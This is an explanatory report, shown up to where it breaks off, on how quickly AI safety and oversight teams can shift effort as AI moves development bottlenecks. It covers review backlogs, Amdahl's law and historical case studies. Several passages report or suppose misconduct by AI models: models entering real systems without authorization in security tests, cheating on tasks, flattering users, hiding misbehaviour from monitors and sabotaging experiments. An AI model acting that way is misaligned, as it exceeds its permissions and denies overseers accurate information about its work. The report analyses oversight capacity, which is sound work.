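# How fast AI safety and governance teams can shift their effort when AI changes what limits them

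## Safety and oversight work at AI companies, and what a bottleneck is

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and sell access to them. Some of their staff make the models more capable, and others check that the models and the way the company builds them are safe. Independent testers and governments also do some of this checking. AI tools now do a growing share of the development work. They speed up some steps far more than others, so the step that holds up the rest keeps changing.

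Code review is one example of a bottleneck. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it goes in. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, can now write these changes faster than colleagues can read them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its shared codebase as of May 2026, and that human review has become a bottleneck.

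Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company that summer for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who could remember reviewing before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. About 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% said they do so less often. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing had no less trouble keeping up, though they may well be the ones with the longest queues. Only about 9% of the developers the researchers emailed took part, and they reported impressions, so the percentages are rough.

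By spring 2026, Anthropic was also making training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models learn partly by trial and reward in these automatically scored tasks, which engineers call reinforcement learning (RL) environments.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the step that limits how much a whole process can produce. If a team can write 300 changes a week and review 120, it finishes 120, and a tool that lets it write 600 only lengthens the queue. The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt built his "theory of constraints" on this point in the 1980s, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies it to AI coding. It cites data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only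 21% more tasks, and review time rose 91%.

A slow machine on an assembly line physically stops the goods behind it, but developers can merge code that no one has read. In the Faros data, heavy AI users merged nearly twice as many changes, while their bug counts rose 9%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. An overloaded checking step may therefore delay work or let it through unchecked. Unchecked work is easier to overlook because no queue forms.

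### Who does oversight, and what limits them

The capability function consists of the teams in an AI company that make models more powerful or turn them into products. The oversight function consists of the people, inside or outside the company, who test, monitor, secure, review or regulate AI systems and their development. Some people do both kinds of work. For example, an engineer does capability work when building an RL environment and oversight work when checking whether a model can cheat in it.

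Oversight covers several jobs with different bottlenecks. Alignment research looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. AI agents can already do much of the labor. Anthropic has had copies of Claude propose their own ideas, run experiments and share their findings on a forum, while a server scored each idea. Only some problems can be scored this way. In a later report on similar agents, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Where nobody can score results automatically, the bottleneck is likely to be researchers' judgment.

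Dangerous-capability testing asks whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers also look for harmful behavior that nobody asked for. Their tests become less informative as models improve. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Anthropic notes that this was about as much as METR could measure without new tasks. Tests can also miss serious problems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems without authorization during security tests, and it later wrote that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Good new tests, and people who can think of them, are in short supply.

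Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, which are programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block content such as requests to write malware. Classifiers run at machine speed, but people still have to decide what they should block and for whom. For example, Anthropic gives security testers and some partners models with weaker safeguards so that they can measure what the models can do or use them for defense. Deciding on borderline uses and users is probably the slow step, though there is little public data on this.

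Security staff protect the models and the company's systems from intruders, and increasingly from the company's own agents. AI has made software flaws easy to find, but fixing them is still slow. In Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that used Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by May 22, 2026. Only 97 (6%) had confirmed patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. That share will understate how many flaws are eventually fixed, because the program started in April and many reports were a few weeks old at most, but the bottleneck had clearly shifted to the maintainers' work of fixing flaws.

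Internal policy staff write the rules on when the company may release a model and who may grant an exception. Their bottleneck is often the wait for a scheduled meeting. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with AI agents, describes exceptions that wait for weekly or monthly committee meetings while the agents finish the code in hours. Anthropic has a reason to make older procedures look slow because it sells such agents, but any committee that meets monthly can keep a request waiting for weeks.

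Outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute, test models they do not own, so they depend on access. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents that came to light in July, and resumed them with new security practices in place. Hiring more staff would not have let the evaluators resume testing sooner.

Regulators and legislators may lack the facts they need. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the same incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered, and more staff in his office would not have produced the answers. The questions included which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

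### Automating a task and moving effort

A company can respond to a new bottleneck by automating the task or by reallocating effort to it. An article in Fortune (2026) on that summer's incidents describes both. OpenAI automated monitoring with tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying model activity, and that trigger an automatic pause if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic reallocated staff, moving about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. A company can also reallocate money, computing power or authority, such as the right to stop a training run.

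Automation can either remove or create the need to reallocate people. OpenAI's alerts are useful only if someone can judge each one within half an hour. If alerts multiply, judging them becomes the bottleneck, and people have to move to that work. A company can also move some things much faster than others. It can transfer authority by memo in a day, while an engineer who has never worked on security will need some weeks to be much help.

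Some organizations manage these shifts more readily than others. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people handle surprises in complex systems, calls this readiness adaptive capacity. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) defines it as a system's potential to adjust how it works when future events, opportunities or disruptions differ from those it has known. This potential has to exist before the disruption occurs. An organization with plenty of adaptive capacity may follow its plan on most days, but its people can tell when the plan no longer fits. This makes adaptive capacity hard to measure, because a well-prepared organization and a brittle one can look alike in a quiet year.

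### The reallocation lag

The reallocation lag is the time between when a bottleneck moves and when effort becomes effective at the new one. The term is not established, but economists divide the delays in economic policy in much the same way. Econlib, an economics website, lists a recognition lag, an implementation lag and an impact lag, and adds that the impact lag may itself contain two lags. For AI companies, it helps to divide the reallocation lag into five stages.

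Noticing ends when someone with influence sees that the limiting step has changed. Deciding ends when someone with authority settles on a response. Moving resources means handing over old work and giving the new task people, budgets, computing power and access permissions. Becoming competent takes up the time of newcomers and of the existing experts who teach them. Taking effect is the delay between good work at the new step and a change in what the company trains or releases.

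Suppose a company has twelve people who can each check ten RL environments a week for reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. On March 2 a new agent lets the company's engineers produce 300 environments a week instead of 100, and the bottleneck moves from writing environments to checking them.

| Stage | Dates (invented) | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
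| Noticing | March 2 to March 30 | The queue grows by 180 a week until a monthly report shows it | 28 |
| Deciding | March 30 to April 13 | Managers agree to move 24 engineers to checking | 14 |
| Moving resources | April 13 to May 4 | The engineers hand over their projects and get access to the training system | 21 |
| Becoming competent | May 4 to June 1 | The engineers learn the work; teaching them cuts the original team's output to 100 a week | 28 |
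| Taking effect | June 1 to June 22 | The larger team checks 360 a week, and a training run that uses its results begins | 21 |

The lag is 112 days, including two weeks for the decision itself. If someone had checked the queue after one week instead of four, the company would have saved 21 days without anybody working faster. By June 1 the queue holds 2,420 environments. The larger team clears 60 a week more than come in, so it needs about forty weeks to catch up, provided no new tool arrives in the meantime. A press release on April 13 saying that 24 engineers had been reassigned would have been accurate, but nothing improved until ten weeks later.

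### The oversight gap

The harm a lag does depends on how much checking is missed while it lasts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for this. AI R&D automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. Someone has oversight of that process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written results for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much oversight people and their tools actually carry out. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight, so unused capacity does not reduce the gap.

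Demand is hard to measure because companies, regulators and the public can disagree about how much checking is worth the money and delay it requires. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level. One can often tell that a gap has grown without knowing how large it is.

AI could narrow the gap in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for oversight. Agents leave logs and written reasoning that reviewers can check, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the demand for oversight.

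Other effects may widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it has. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions to review each week, and their errors may be harder to spot. Researchers who stop doing the hands-on work can lose the detailed knowledge that helps them notice problems, and a company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people who could check the work. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more because the next model may be a bigger jump. Hours that automation frees could go into oversight, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may instead go into more capability work, which increases the need for oversight. They present all of these effects as possibilities and propose metrics that companies could use to find out which ones prevail.

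An organization with enough capacity may still do too little oversight, because it may skip checks out of negligence or to save money and time. In the invented company, capacity reaches 360 checks a week in June, while demand is 300. If managers then push for speed and the team properly examines only 200, oversight falls 100 checks a week short of demand, even though the company has enough trained people.

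Something like this happens in real reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and one interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Habit has a similar effect. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

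## Theory: how a bottleneck moves and why oversight might lag

The standard formula for how much a bottleneck limits speed comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, thought that linking processors to share a job would speed up computers less than many engineers in the 1960s hoped. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were "housekeeping", such as managing data, which a computer had to do one step at a time. Even if engineers cut that share by half or a little more, the whole job could run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors they added.

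Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but people later condensed the argument into a formula, Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on the part that became faster, s is how many times faster that part now is, and 1 − p is the share that takes as long as before. Suppose a job takes ten hours and half of it becomes eight times faster. That half now takes about 38 minutes, the other half still takes five hours, and the whole job is 1.78 times faster. Even if the fast half took no time, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

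AI can raise s by doing its existing tasks faster, or raise p by taking over tasks that people used to do. In the ten-hour job, raising s from 8 to infinity lifts the speedup from 1.78 to 2. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining human work at the same eightfold speed, the speedup rises to 2.91. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model of AI research, in which technical progress gets more research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A company whose reviewers are already behind gains little from a faster code-writing agent and a lot from an agent that can do half of the reviewing.

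Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to itself. It reports a queue for code review, and says that staff working with its models now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. It suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organization can have.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's work has two stages, production and review. Half the staff work on each stage, and each half can handle one unit a month. Then AI makes production eight times faster but doesn't speed up review.

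| Arrangement | Staff producing | Staff reviewing | Units produced per month | Units reviewed per month | Change in backlog per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With AI, nobody moves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| With AI, balanced split | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0 |
| With AI, everyone reviews | 0 | all | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Review also twice as fast, balanced split | 1/5 | 4/5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

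With AI, the whole staff could produce 16 units a month or review 2. If a share x of the staff produces, they make 16x units and the rest can review 2(1 − x). The two amounts are equal when x is 1/9. Since half the staff were producers before, seven of every nine producers have to become reviewers.

The balanced output of 1.78 is the same number that Amdahl's law gave for the ten-hour job. The law assumes that time saved on the fast part goes straight to the slow part. This happens automatically when one person writes a program and then checks it, but a company with separate teams still finishes one unit a month, even with the faster tool, until somebody changes teams.

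If the company takes three months to respond, the backlog reaches 21 units. Moving to the balanced split then stops the backlog from growing but clears none of it. The fastest way to clear it is to stop production and have everyone review, which takes 10.5 months. Each month of delay adds three and a half months of clearing up. Few companies would stop producing for that long. If 5% of the staff carried on producing, clearing the backlog would take about 19 months.

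After 13.5 months the company has caught up. It has reviewed 24 units, as many as if it had found the balanced split on the first day, because the producers stockpiled work during the delay. The company loses time if the 21 stockpiled units wait for review. Managers can avoid that by releasing them unreviewed, but then customers get unchecked units.

The company also needs the bottleneck to stay where it is for those 13.5 months, which is less likely if AI progress speeds itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating, even with no growth in staff or computing power, if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising.

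### What the example assumes

The example treats staff as interchangeable, so a producer reviews as well as an experienced reviewer from the first day. In practice, new reviewers need training and make coordination harder. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) draws on Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication it needs much faster than the headcount. Growing a team from 12 to 36 people raises the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 66 to 630. Training and coordination would therefore make the backlog take longer than 10.5 months to clear.

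Every unit in the example also needs the same amount of review, however it was made. Liang defends a similar claim. In Liang's model, people have to specify what they want, check the results, correct errors and divide the task into pieces, and each job grows in proportion to the size of the task. In one simulation, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort. Liang concedes that this proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Work that a machine can check, such as code with good tests or mathematics with formal proofs, is an important exception, because human checking time need not grow with output.

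In the example, production continues at full speed while the backlog grows, but the company could limit production. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on AI coding, recommends limiting input when one stage becomes much faster. It gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from contributors who are not yet trusted. If the company capped production at one unit a month, no backlog would form. It would lose 0.78 units of output a month because of its slow response, and most of its producers would have nothing to do, which would make them easier to move. Under a cap, the capability function therefore loses output because of the lag, which gives it a reason to help shorten the lag.

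### How far one kind of work can replace another

A slow step holds back the rest of a process when other work can't easily replace it. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, a process needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so adding more of only one is useless. At higher values, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs to AI research that could become bottlenecks if little can replace them, including human labor, data and the computing power for experiments. Moving staff will do little to relieve a shortage of computing power.

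Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used this theory to estimate how much more research each researcher gets done now that Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per person. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has not sped up the other half, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

With fixed proportions, extra code is useless unless other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, grows with it. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double that other work by giving it all their hours, so they would have no reason to more than double their code, which is the same limit Amdahl's law gives. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so fixed proportions cannot be right under Kwa's assumptions.

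| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | How much faster coding must be per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

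The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if it had become vastly faster to write, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a modest speedup is enough, because researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. Kwa finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times faster or that researchers spend less than 17% of their time on it, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Kwa's central estimate is that each researcher gets about 2.5 times as much done, after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. AI progress as a whole would speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power.

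The factor of eight is the weak point, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 times, and "then the argument falls apart". Under Kwa's own equations, 2.5 times as much real code would require coding to be only about five times faster, rather than 114 times, even if σ = 0.3. Code and other research work could therefore be poor substitutes after all.

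One commenter also objected that Kwa assumes researchers divide their time well and infers that substitution is fairly easy. Someone who instead assumed that substitution is hard could infer from the same figures that researchers are writing too much code. The same commenter thought that most of the new code goes into products, which may be good business but isn't research, and that staff may write more code because it is easy to count. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, said the bottleneck was now good product ideas, which turn up about as often as before.

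The disagreement over how well people divide their time matters a great deal for the reallocation lag. Kwa assumes that researchers have already adjusted, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a company divides labor and computing power to maximize research output. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating long-run growth, but they set the lag to zero, so the models can't be used to estimate how long an adjustment takes.

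How well one task can substitute for another also depends on what a company measures. Writing more code can make up for less review if the company counts the features it ships, because unreviewed code usually works, but it can't make up for the added risk that a serious flaw gets through. A company that tracks only shipped features may therefore not notice that review is a bottleneck.

### Whether oversight adapts more slowly

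The theory so far is not specific to oversight. The backlog would grow in the same way if the two stages were designing and manufacturing chips. The claim that oversight teams adapt more slowly than capability teams needs further premises. People who make it usually argue that the results of safety work are harder to measure, that the work relies more on judgment, that safety teams lack authority over other teams' staff, and that incentives favor capability.

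### Results that are hard to measure

A team that cannot measure its results will be slow to notice that its bottleneck has moved and to learn whether its response worked. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research for this reason, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior and so look safer than they are.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they have a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", such as biology, they have to interpret the results, but experiments settle many disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue, and disagreements persist. Capability research benefits greatly from clear metrics. Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science, but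 some of it is conceptual, for instance when people try to work out how a model might come to deceive its developers but can't yet test for it. He worries most about automating conceptual research.

Jan Wehner has tried to forecast the order in which AI will make five areas of safety research and five of capability research ten times faster. He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the quality of its feedback, how much it relies on engineering rather than new insights, and how much a shortage of computing power slows it. The scores combine his own judgments with those of three AI models, with more weight on his own. He then took a weighted average of each area's scores.

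Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. A higher score means that AI should speed the area up sooner. Four of the five capability areas scored above every safety area. The exception was new algorithms for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, where computing power is the main constraint. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest overall (7.35), and alignment theory scored lowest (4.04). The highest-scoring safety areas were testing for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they are misaligned (5.78).

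Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He gives no dates, and he says the result is sensitive to weights he is quite uncertain about. Feedback quality contributes most to capability research's lead, with an average score of 7.5 against 3.4 for safety. The need for computing power favors safety research, which needs less of it and can gain more from cheap AI labor. If his scores and other weights stayed the same, the weight on computing power would have to more than double for the overall averages to be equal. So if the scores are about right, the ranking is less fragile than his caution might suggest.

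One commenter disputed the scores, arguing that capability research will become harder to measure as models improve. Once a model can do most week-long tasks, testing an improvement on hard tasks will take a week or more, while many safety questions can still be answered with tasks that take minutes or hours. Wehner's forecast is also about how fast AI can speed up each kind of research, not how quickly people can shift their effort. If he is right, safety work will increasingly be the slow step and more people will need to move to it, but they might still move quickly.

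Carlsmith replies more broadly that evaluation problems also slow down capability research. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capability research depends on, and a model that flatters its users could endorse a company's flawed plan for building a better model. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve such problems, and safety teams could use many of the solutions. But Carlsmith cautions that the solutions may arrive too late, when AI is already speeding up its own development, and that undetected errors in alignment research may do more harm than errors elsewhere.

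Automated work can also be easier to inspect than human work, because agents leave the detailed logs that Chan and colleagues describe. A company that runs eight times as many agents can use more computing power to run eight times as many copies of a monitoring model, so this part of review does not stay fixed as it does in the worked example. But people still have to judge the alerts, and eight times as many agents may produce eight times as many alerts.

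### Work that relies on judgment

Someone who moves to a job with clear instructions can be useful within days, but may need years to learn a job that depends on judgment. If AI automates the first kind of job and not the second, the remaining bottleneck will be work that newcomers cannot easily do. This lengthens the stage of the reallocation lag in which people become competent.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, predicts roughly this for alignment research and divides the work into four categories.

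| Type of work | Example | Expected automation, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Nearly complete within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | Progressing, with no sign of a wall soon |
| Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI helps people do perhaps twice as much; no big change within 18 months |
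| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to go |

Formalization means turning a vague worry into an answerable question. Africa argues that this is the main bottleneck, and reports that three of the five research programs his team follows have, by their own account, not yet found the right precise questions. An AI can suggest twenty ways to define a problem, but a person still has to recognize which one captures the original worry. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying people to run experiments and instead invest in senior researchers with good judgment, who are scarce. Moving fifty product engineers to an alignment team would do little to relieve this bottleneck.

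Africa admits that there is little evidence on formalization and that he knows of no good benchmark for it. He says the forecast could fail if better ways to check claims about alignment turned some formalization into ordinary technical work. It could also fail if good research taste turned out to be a by-product of general reasoning ability, because models could then acquire it suddenly.

Capability research relies on judgment too. Its leaders must decide which experiments get scarce computing power, and Anthropic says people still have the advantage in choosing problems and knowing which results to trust in AI research generally. The premise is strongest for conceptual alignment research and much weaker for monitoring, security or routine testing. Carlsmith also thinks automated experiments could help with conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments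 on how well people judge difficult arguments with AI help, and companies could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. This depends on the automated researchers not sabotaging the experiments, which is one reason Carlsmith also wants companies to slow capability development enough to leave time for checking.

### Authority over other teams' staff

In the worked example, seven of every nine producers have to become reviewers, which the head of reviewing usually cannot order. Someone in charge of both teams has to agree, and the head of production may object. A bottleneck within the capability function is easier to deal with, because one manager may control both the team with spare time and the team that needs help. Safety teams would therefore lose time mainly in deciding to move resources and in moving them. This premise is plausible, but it is based on how companies usually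 work, not on data comparing safety and capability teams.

If a safety team has AI agents to do the work, it may not need other teams' staff. It then needs computing power, which is easier to transfer than people, although capability teams want it too.

The right to stop production can also substitute for the right to move people. For example, OpenAI expects the teams that receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they have not cleared an alert within 30 minutes, and they do not have to call a meeting or win an argument about priorities first. A rule like this covers only dangers that somebody has foreseen and that a monitor can detect, but it caps production, so unchecked work cannot pile up while managers look for more reviewers.

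### Incentives and access to models

Companies earn money from more capable models and may lose customers and staff if they fall behind a competitor. Anthropic writes that without global coordination, companies will have to make difficult decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Wehner's average score for companies' incentive to automate research was 9.1 for capability research and 4.0 for safety research. These incentives can lengthen every stage of the lag in oversight, because managers look harder for problems that delay a product, approve fixes for them sooner and release better staff to work on them.

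Carlsmith notes that AI systems are generally much better at tasks people have worked hard to make them good at, by building suitable software and collecting examples. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work and few experts to judge it. If a company puts its best engineers on automating capability research, safety research could fall behind even if it were no harder to automate.

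Still, commercial pressure supports safety work on failures that customers or governments would notice. A model that cheats on its tasks is a poor product, and an agent that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and regulation. This pressure does much less to support work on dangers that have not yet appeared.

Companies could also offset the incentives by giving safety teams new models first. Wehner suggests that a company might reserve each new model for safety research for its first month. Outside groups currently get new models later than companies do. *Model access for third parties* estimates that publicly available models will probably be three to six months behind the best models inside companies, and argues that equal access might be worth more to outside groups than ten times as many staff. That estimate assumes that the help researchers get from AI will grow faster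 and faster. As a precedent for some early access, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes a program that let outside researchers test reasoning models before release.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what a head start could achieve. Suppose reviewers get a tool that doubles their speed before the producers get theirs. If nobody moves to reviewing for the first three months of faster production, the backlog reaches 18 units instead of 21. That is only slightly smaller, but the time needed to clear it falls by more than half, from 10.5 months to 4.5, because everyone who then moves to reviewing can use the tool. This works only if the new model is good at reviewing, and safety teams would have to spend part of their head start finding out whether it is.

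## Studies of other workplaces: how long it takes to redesign work

The worked example in the last section assumed that a company takes three months to respond. Economists have studied how long companies in other industries took to reorganize around a new technology, and they cite the electric motor most often.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories replaced this system with separate electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Twenty years into this change, in 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the work of the economist Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*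 (1990), David used this history to explain why companies had bought so many computers with so little effect on productivity statistics.

Many factory owners first added motors to the equipment they already had. In this stage, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). In the 1920s owners built new plants with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. These buildings did not have to support heavy shafts, so owners could put the machines on one floor in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

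Electricity's share of the power used in US manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In the same decade, manufacturers' total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used, grew by more than 5% a year. It had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before that.

Owners had good reason to wait, because their old plants still worked, so replacing them did not pay, and electricity became much cheaper only around 1914 to 1917. David and Wright also attribute some of the 1920s rise in productivity to the end of mass immigration, which pushed up wages and led employers to hire more carefully. Slow redesign therefore explains only part of the delay. An AI company doesn't have to wait for drive shafts to wear out, but it can still get stuck as factories did with group drive, adding new technology without redesigning the work.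 For instance, it might give every reviewer an AI assistant but keep the same queue, sign-offs and monthly meeting.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models what happens while companies reorganize around a technology such as electricity or computing. To benefit from the technology, companies also have to invest in things like new processes and training, which national accounts measure poorly.

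Suppose a company takes 20 of its 100 employees off their usual work for a year to redesign how it operates. It pays the same wages and sells about 20% less, so its productivity appears to fall by a fifth, although the 20 people have made something valuable. Once the new process is in use, sales rise without any measured investment, and productivity appears to grow faster than it really does. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected US statistics for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, their estimate of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

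Part of the dip in the statistics is an illusion, but the drop in oversight work is real, because the 20 people have stopped checking things. Weekly checks at the invented company in the first section followed a small J-curve, falling from 120 to 100 while experienced staff taught the newcomers. A manager who judged the move by the number of checks in May would have concluded that it had failed, and might have reversed it just before it began to help.

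### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a dip inside individual manufacturers. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories for 2021. Of the roughly 28,500 plants in the sample, 22.8% used AI (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). The researchers also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and tracked growth among those that survived until 2021. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly of older kinds, such as machine vision and forecasting.

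The study estimated the initial loss in three ways, each time as the fall in total factor productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use.

| Comparison | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plants that used more AI in 2021, against otherwise similar plants that used less | 1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% |
| Plants that used more AI in 2021 only because they did not lack AI expertise | about 44% |

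The last estimate tries to account for the possibility that well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look better than it is. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this barrier used more AI, and the researchers argue that the barrier otherwise has little to do with productivity. The 44% applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on this barrier, about 3% of the sample. These plants tended to be poorly prepared because less of their information was in digital form. The researchers don't present the figure as definitive, and its direction is more reliable than its size.

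Measurement problems don't fully explain the losses. Plants that adopted AI built up more work-in-progress inventory (half-finished goods waiting for the next step). The researchers expected this, because speeding up one step can put it out of balance with the steps around it. Among firms that survived, those that used AI by 2017 grew faster from then until 2021. The data don't include the year each firm adopted AI, so the researchers can't tell how long the losses lasted.

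McElheran and colleagues found that the effect varied with a firm's age. The youngest firms showed gains from the start, while plants at least 25 years old suffered most of the damage. About half of the older plants' loss came from giving up management practices that had worked. Fewer ordinary employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. These practices had helped workers notice and report problems, so the older plants lost some of their oversight while they installed the new technology.

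In MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran adds that companies that were digital from the beginning "have a much easier ride". AI companies are young and digital, so if the pattern holds for them, they should adapt with smaller losses than a car-parts factory from the 1980s. Their safety teams may still adapt more slowly than their product teams.

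### What executives reported in 2025

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at US companies between November 2025 and January 2026. About 59% of the companies had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. The planned investments were small, with a median of $35,000 for 2026, while the median company had 118 employees. Companies planned to spend more than half of their AI budgets on operating costs such as subscriptions and training, and about a quarter to a third on building or customizing systems.

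The executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a gain of only 0.6% from the executives' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment. The executives expected a 3.0% gain for 2026, while their revenue and employment forecasts implied 1.8%.

The implied gain for 2026 equals the gain the executives thought they had already made in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue may follow about a year after work improves. In that case, the "taking effect" stage of the reallocation lag would last about a year. But the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same executives, who may have overestimated what AI had done for them. A safety team that made a similar mistake would have no revenue figure to check its estimate against.

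The executives also expected routine clerical work to shrink as a share of jobs, mostly at large companies, and skilled technical work to grow, partly at small ones. Baslandze and colleagues infer that labor may move more between companies than within them.

### Why organizations keep old allocations

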